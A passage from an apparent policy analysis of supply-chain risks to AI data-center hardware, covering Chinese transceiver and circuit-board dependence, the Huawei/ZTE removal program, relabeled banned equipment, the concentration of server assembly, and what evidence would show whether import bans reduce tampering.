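Optical transceivers are the clearest example of the dependence. A single NVIDIA GB200 cluster needs nearly 18,500 of them, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *China's Hidden Point of Leverage* (2026), and the Chinese companies Innolight and Eoptolink supply most of the high-speed ones in American data centers. Transceivers sold under a Western label may also come from a Chinese manufacturer. Fusion Worldwide, a parts distributor that would profit if buyers looked for alternatives, says the two companies supply about 60% of NVIDIA's 800-gigabit transceivers. It also says no one has publicly reported a confirmed case of a Chinese transceiver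 supplier gaining access to data.

*Trump's China crackdown could target AI data center gear* (Hendel and Desrochers, 2026) reported in August that the US government was considering an import ban on Chinese transceivers. A month later, *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs* (Lee and Cheng, 2026) reported that the FCC's new restrictions did not cover them. An immediate ban would have been hard to carry out because Western competitors could not replace the volume of the two Chinese suppliers within 12 to 24 months, Counterpoint Research estimates. According to Electronics360, Washington has meanwhile put Innolight on a list of companies allegedly backed by the Chinese military, and Innolight denies the allegation.

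Circuit boards get less attention but may matter more for tampering, because a rerouted track inside a board is very hard to find. A handful of mainland Chinese companies, including Victory Giant, make advanced boards and are competing for AI server orders, according to City News Service, a Chinese outlet. A server assembled in Houston could contain one of these boards. US lawmakers are considering a requirement to buy defense electronics components domestically, according to Traders Union's *U.S. PCB dependence on China raises AI and defense supply risks*, but it would not apply to a private AI company.

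The power supplies come mainly from Taiwanese companies such as Delta and Lite-On, which have factories in China and elsewhere. Resistors and capacitors come from many countries, and an assembler may switch suppliers without telling the final customer. As Dickinson Wright's *The FCC Looks Inside the Box* notes, the FCC's component rule exempts these passive parts, so a customs form listing a disguised implant as a resistor would raise no questions.

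Suppliers are also opening component plants in Thailand and Vietnam, though The Decoder reports that the plants don't yet match Chinese production standards. Moving production to a Chinese-owned plant abroad, such as Innolight's factory in Thailand, does little to address the concern that Chinese law could compel the owner to cooperate with the government.

### What removing Huawei and ZTE has cost

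The United States pays small telecom carriers to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment. The FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026) puts the approved cost estimates at $4.98 billion. Congress at first provided only $1.9 billion, and the FCC borrowed the remaining $3.08 billion in March 2025. It has since repaid the loan with proceeds from a spectrum auction, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury* (2026).

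By June 2026, carriers had certified 53 of 126 rip-and-replace projects as complete, up from 13 in December (Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026)). Most of the others received extensions past the May deadline. About 35% of the carriers that sent a recent update had trouble getting replacement equipment, and smaller numbers blamed labor shortages, bad weather or permits. The FCC proposed a $14,000 fine for one company that had refused to let inspectors into two sites.

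An AI company could probably replace its switches faster than a telecom carrier could replace its equipment, since it doesn't have to send crews up rural cell towers. But it would compete for the same scarce equipment, and its expensive GPUs would sit idle for as long as the network was down. Excluding a supplier before construction is much cheaper than removing its equipment afterwards.

The FCC counts the equipment that carriers have removed and the money they have spent, not evidence of tampering. The removal program has reduced the opportunities for Huawei or ZTE to spy through the carriers' networks, but its results don't show whether either company ever did.

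Until June 2026, the US government was paying to remove old equipment while allowing sales of similar models it had approved earlier, according to FDD's *FCC Introduces New Bans on Chinese-Produced Equipment Linked to Cyber Risks* (2026).

### Banned parts under other names

Bans work only if buyers can recognize the banned product. The Intercept (2021) and the trade publication IPVM found that the US Air Force, Army, Navy and other agencies had bought cameras and recorders made by Dahua and Hikvision after Congress banned them. The equipment carried other brands. IPVM recognized one model by its software and port layout, and another by the position of its screws. It also found a Huawei processor in a Honeywell-branded camera.

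The Army bought a Dahua recorder to store video of fish at a dam project in Washington State. The team had checked the brand and reseller names, and neither was on the banned list. The purchasing system relied on sellers to certify their own products, and resellers relied on what manufacturers told them.

Deliberate fraud is harder to stop. Biometric Update describes a criminal complaint that accuses the chief executive of Packetalk, a small American surveillance company, of hiding where his products came from, in some cases by covering Dahua's logo with Packetalk's.

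These cases are good evidence that banning a brand does not keep out all of its products, but they are not evidence of spying, since the government had published no proof that either manufacturer spied on its customers. In its July 2026 order, the FCC asked for comments on rules about relabeled products and on requiring a hardware bill of materials, a list of the parts in each device. Such a list would help honest resellers, but a dishonest one could falsify it undetected unless someone occasionally opened the product to check, as IPVM did.

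The known state operations are a more serious problem for rules based on origin. A buyer who trusted only American companies would have accepted the bugged IBM typewriters and most of the servers and firewalls in the NSA's leaked catalog. A typical ban on hostile countries would not have kept out the exploding pagers. These cases show that a trusted origin is weak evidence that a particular device is clean, though they don't show that Chinese suppliers are safe.

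### Few factories or many

Inspection is cheaper when a few companies assemble most of the servers. If Foxconn builds 40% of the world's AI servers, a few permanent teams at its plants could photograph a large share of all GPU boards before the cold plates go on. Hundreds of small assemblers would each need their own cameras, known-good references for comparison, and vetted staff.

An attacker inside one plant could also gain access to many customers. Foxconn's American target would amount to 2,000 racks a week, or 144,000 GPUs at 72 per rack. An insider who altered one rack in a thousand could reach about 100 racks a year, and buyers would have little chance of finding them by sampling. The damage could be larger if the insider corrupted a shared tool, such as the station that writes the first firmware.

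Buyers also find it hard to demand better security from so few suppliers. The Foundation for American Innovation lists reduced leverage in procurement among the problems with AI hardware. According to iFeng, Liu said in an interview that customers had booked all of Foxconn's capacity for at least the next year and a half. A customer that insists on auditing the production line may therefore lose its place in the queue.

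Using two or three independent factories can make tampering easier to detect, because an inspector can compare boards from each. An attacker would have to make the same change in all of them to avoid a mismatch. Legitimate part substitutions complicate the comparison, and it fails if every factory buys its bare boards from the same tampered source.

### What changes when assembly moves

Moving a plant from China to Texas makes it harder for Chinese officials to enter it, question its managers or quietly place someone on the line. This reduces the risk of the kind of factory tampering that Bloomberg alleged. The benefit is smaller if the owner still has large operations in China, as Foxconn does. Chinese authorities opened tax and land-use investigations into Foxconn in 2023. Nothing suggests they wanted it to tamper with servers, but they could use the same kind of pressure for that purpose.

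Moving assembly to another country also gives that country's government more access to the hardware. An American AI company may welcome a move to Texas, but a buyer in Brazil or India might reasonably worry more about a server shipped from there, because the NSA has a record of intercepting equipment in transit.

A plant in the United States can more easily run background checks that an American customer trusts, but it also has to hire quickly. Liu said Foxconn would increase its American workforce from 8,000 to more than 10,000 by the end of the year, according to Taiwan News. New employees can be bribed or threatened in any country, and an insider with a plausible repair job can tamper with equipment without the government's help.

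If a rack goes by truck from Houston to a data center elsewhere in Texas, the last part of its journey is shorter and easier to guard. But its boards may already have traveled from China or Taiwan to Mexico and then across another border. An attacker could intercept them on any of these trips, before the final assembler covers and seals them. Moving only final assembly therefore protects best against tampering during that step. For more protection, a company would have to know where its boards and modules came from and guard their shipments as carefully as it guards the finished racks.

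Another server assembly plant in Texas would not prevent a shortage of replacement parts either, which would cause harm without any tampering. A consultancy's report described in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* predicts that China may delay shipments of generators, transformers and other components that American data centers need for repairs.

### Data that would show an effect

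The United States may be missing a chance to collect evidence from the Huawei and ZTE equipment removed from its networks. Laboratories could examine a random sample before disposal and compare it with similar equipment from other manufacturers. They would need to record counterfeits, ordinary security flaws and deliberate changes separately, because badly written code is not proof of a back door. The results would apply more to telecom equipment than to GPU servers, but they would at least test the assumption behind the bans.

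A drop in state tampering would be much harder to measure than a drop in counterfeits, which are common enough that inspecting samples from before and after a ban is practical. Suppose that one server in 1,000 contains an implant and a ban halves that rate. Researchers would have to inspect about 47,000 servers from before the ban and 47,000 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even if the inspections made no mistakes. The true rate is probably far lower, which would require even larger samples.

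For implants, detailed records of individual cases would be more useful. Each should show where the tampering happened, who had access, and whether a ban in force at the time would have kept the device out. The argument for bans would be much stronger if most confirmed cases began with a supplier under a hostile government's control. If most began in transit or with a bribed employee, companies would do better to spend the money on sealed shipments, factory imaging and staff vetting.

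Companies would have to share these cases before anyone could count them. IAPS recommends a system for AI companies and governments to share information about incidents and near misses, and notes that most AI companies have no duty to report them. The reports should also include failed attempts, because a ban might work by pushing attackers toward a different supplier, shipping route or employee, and a list of successful attacks alone would not show that.
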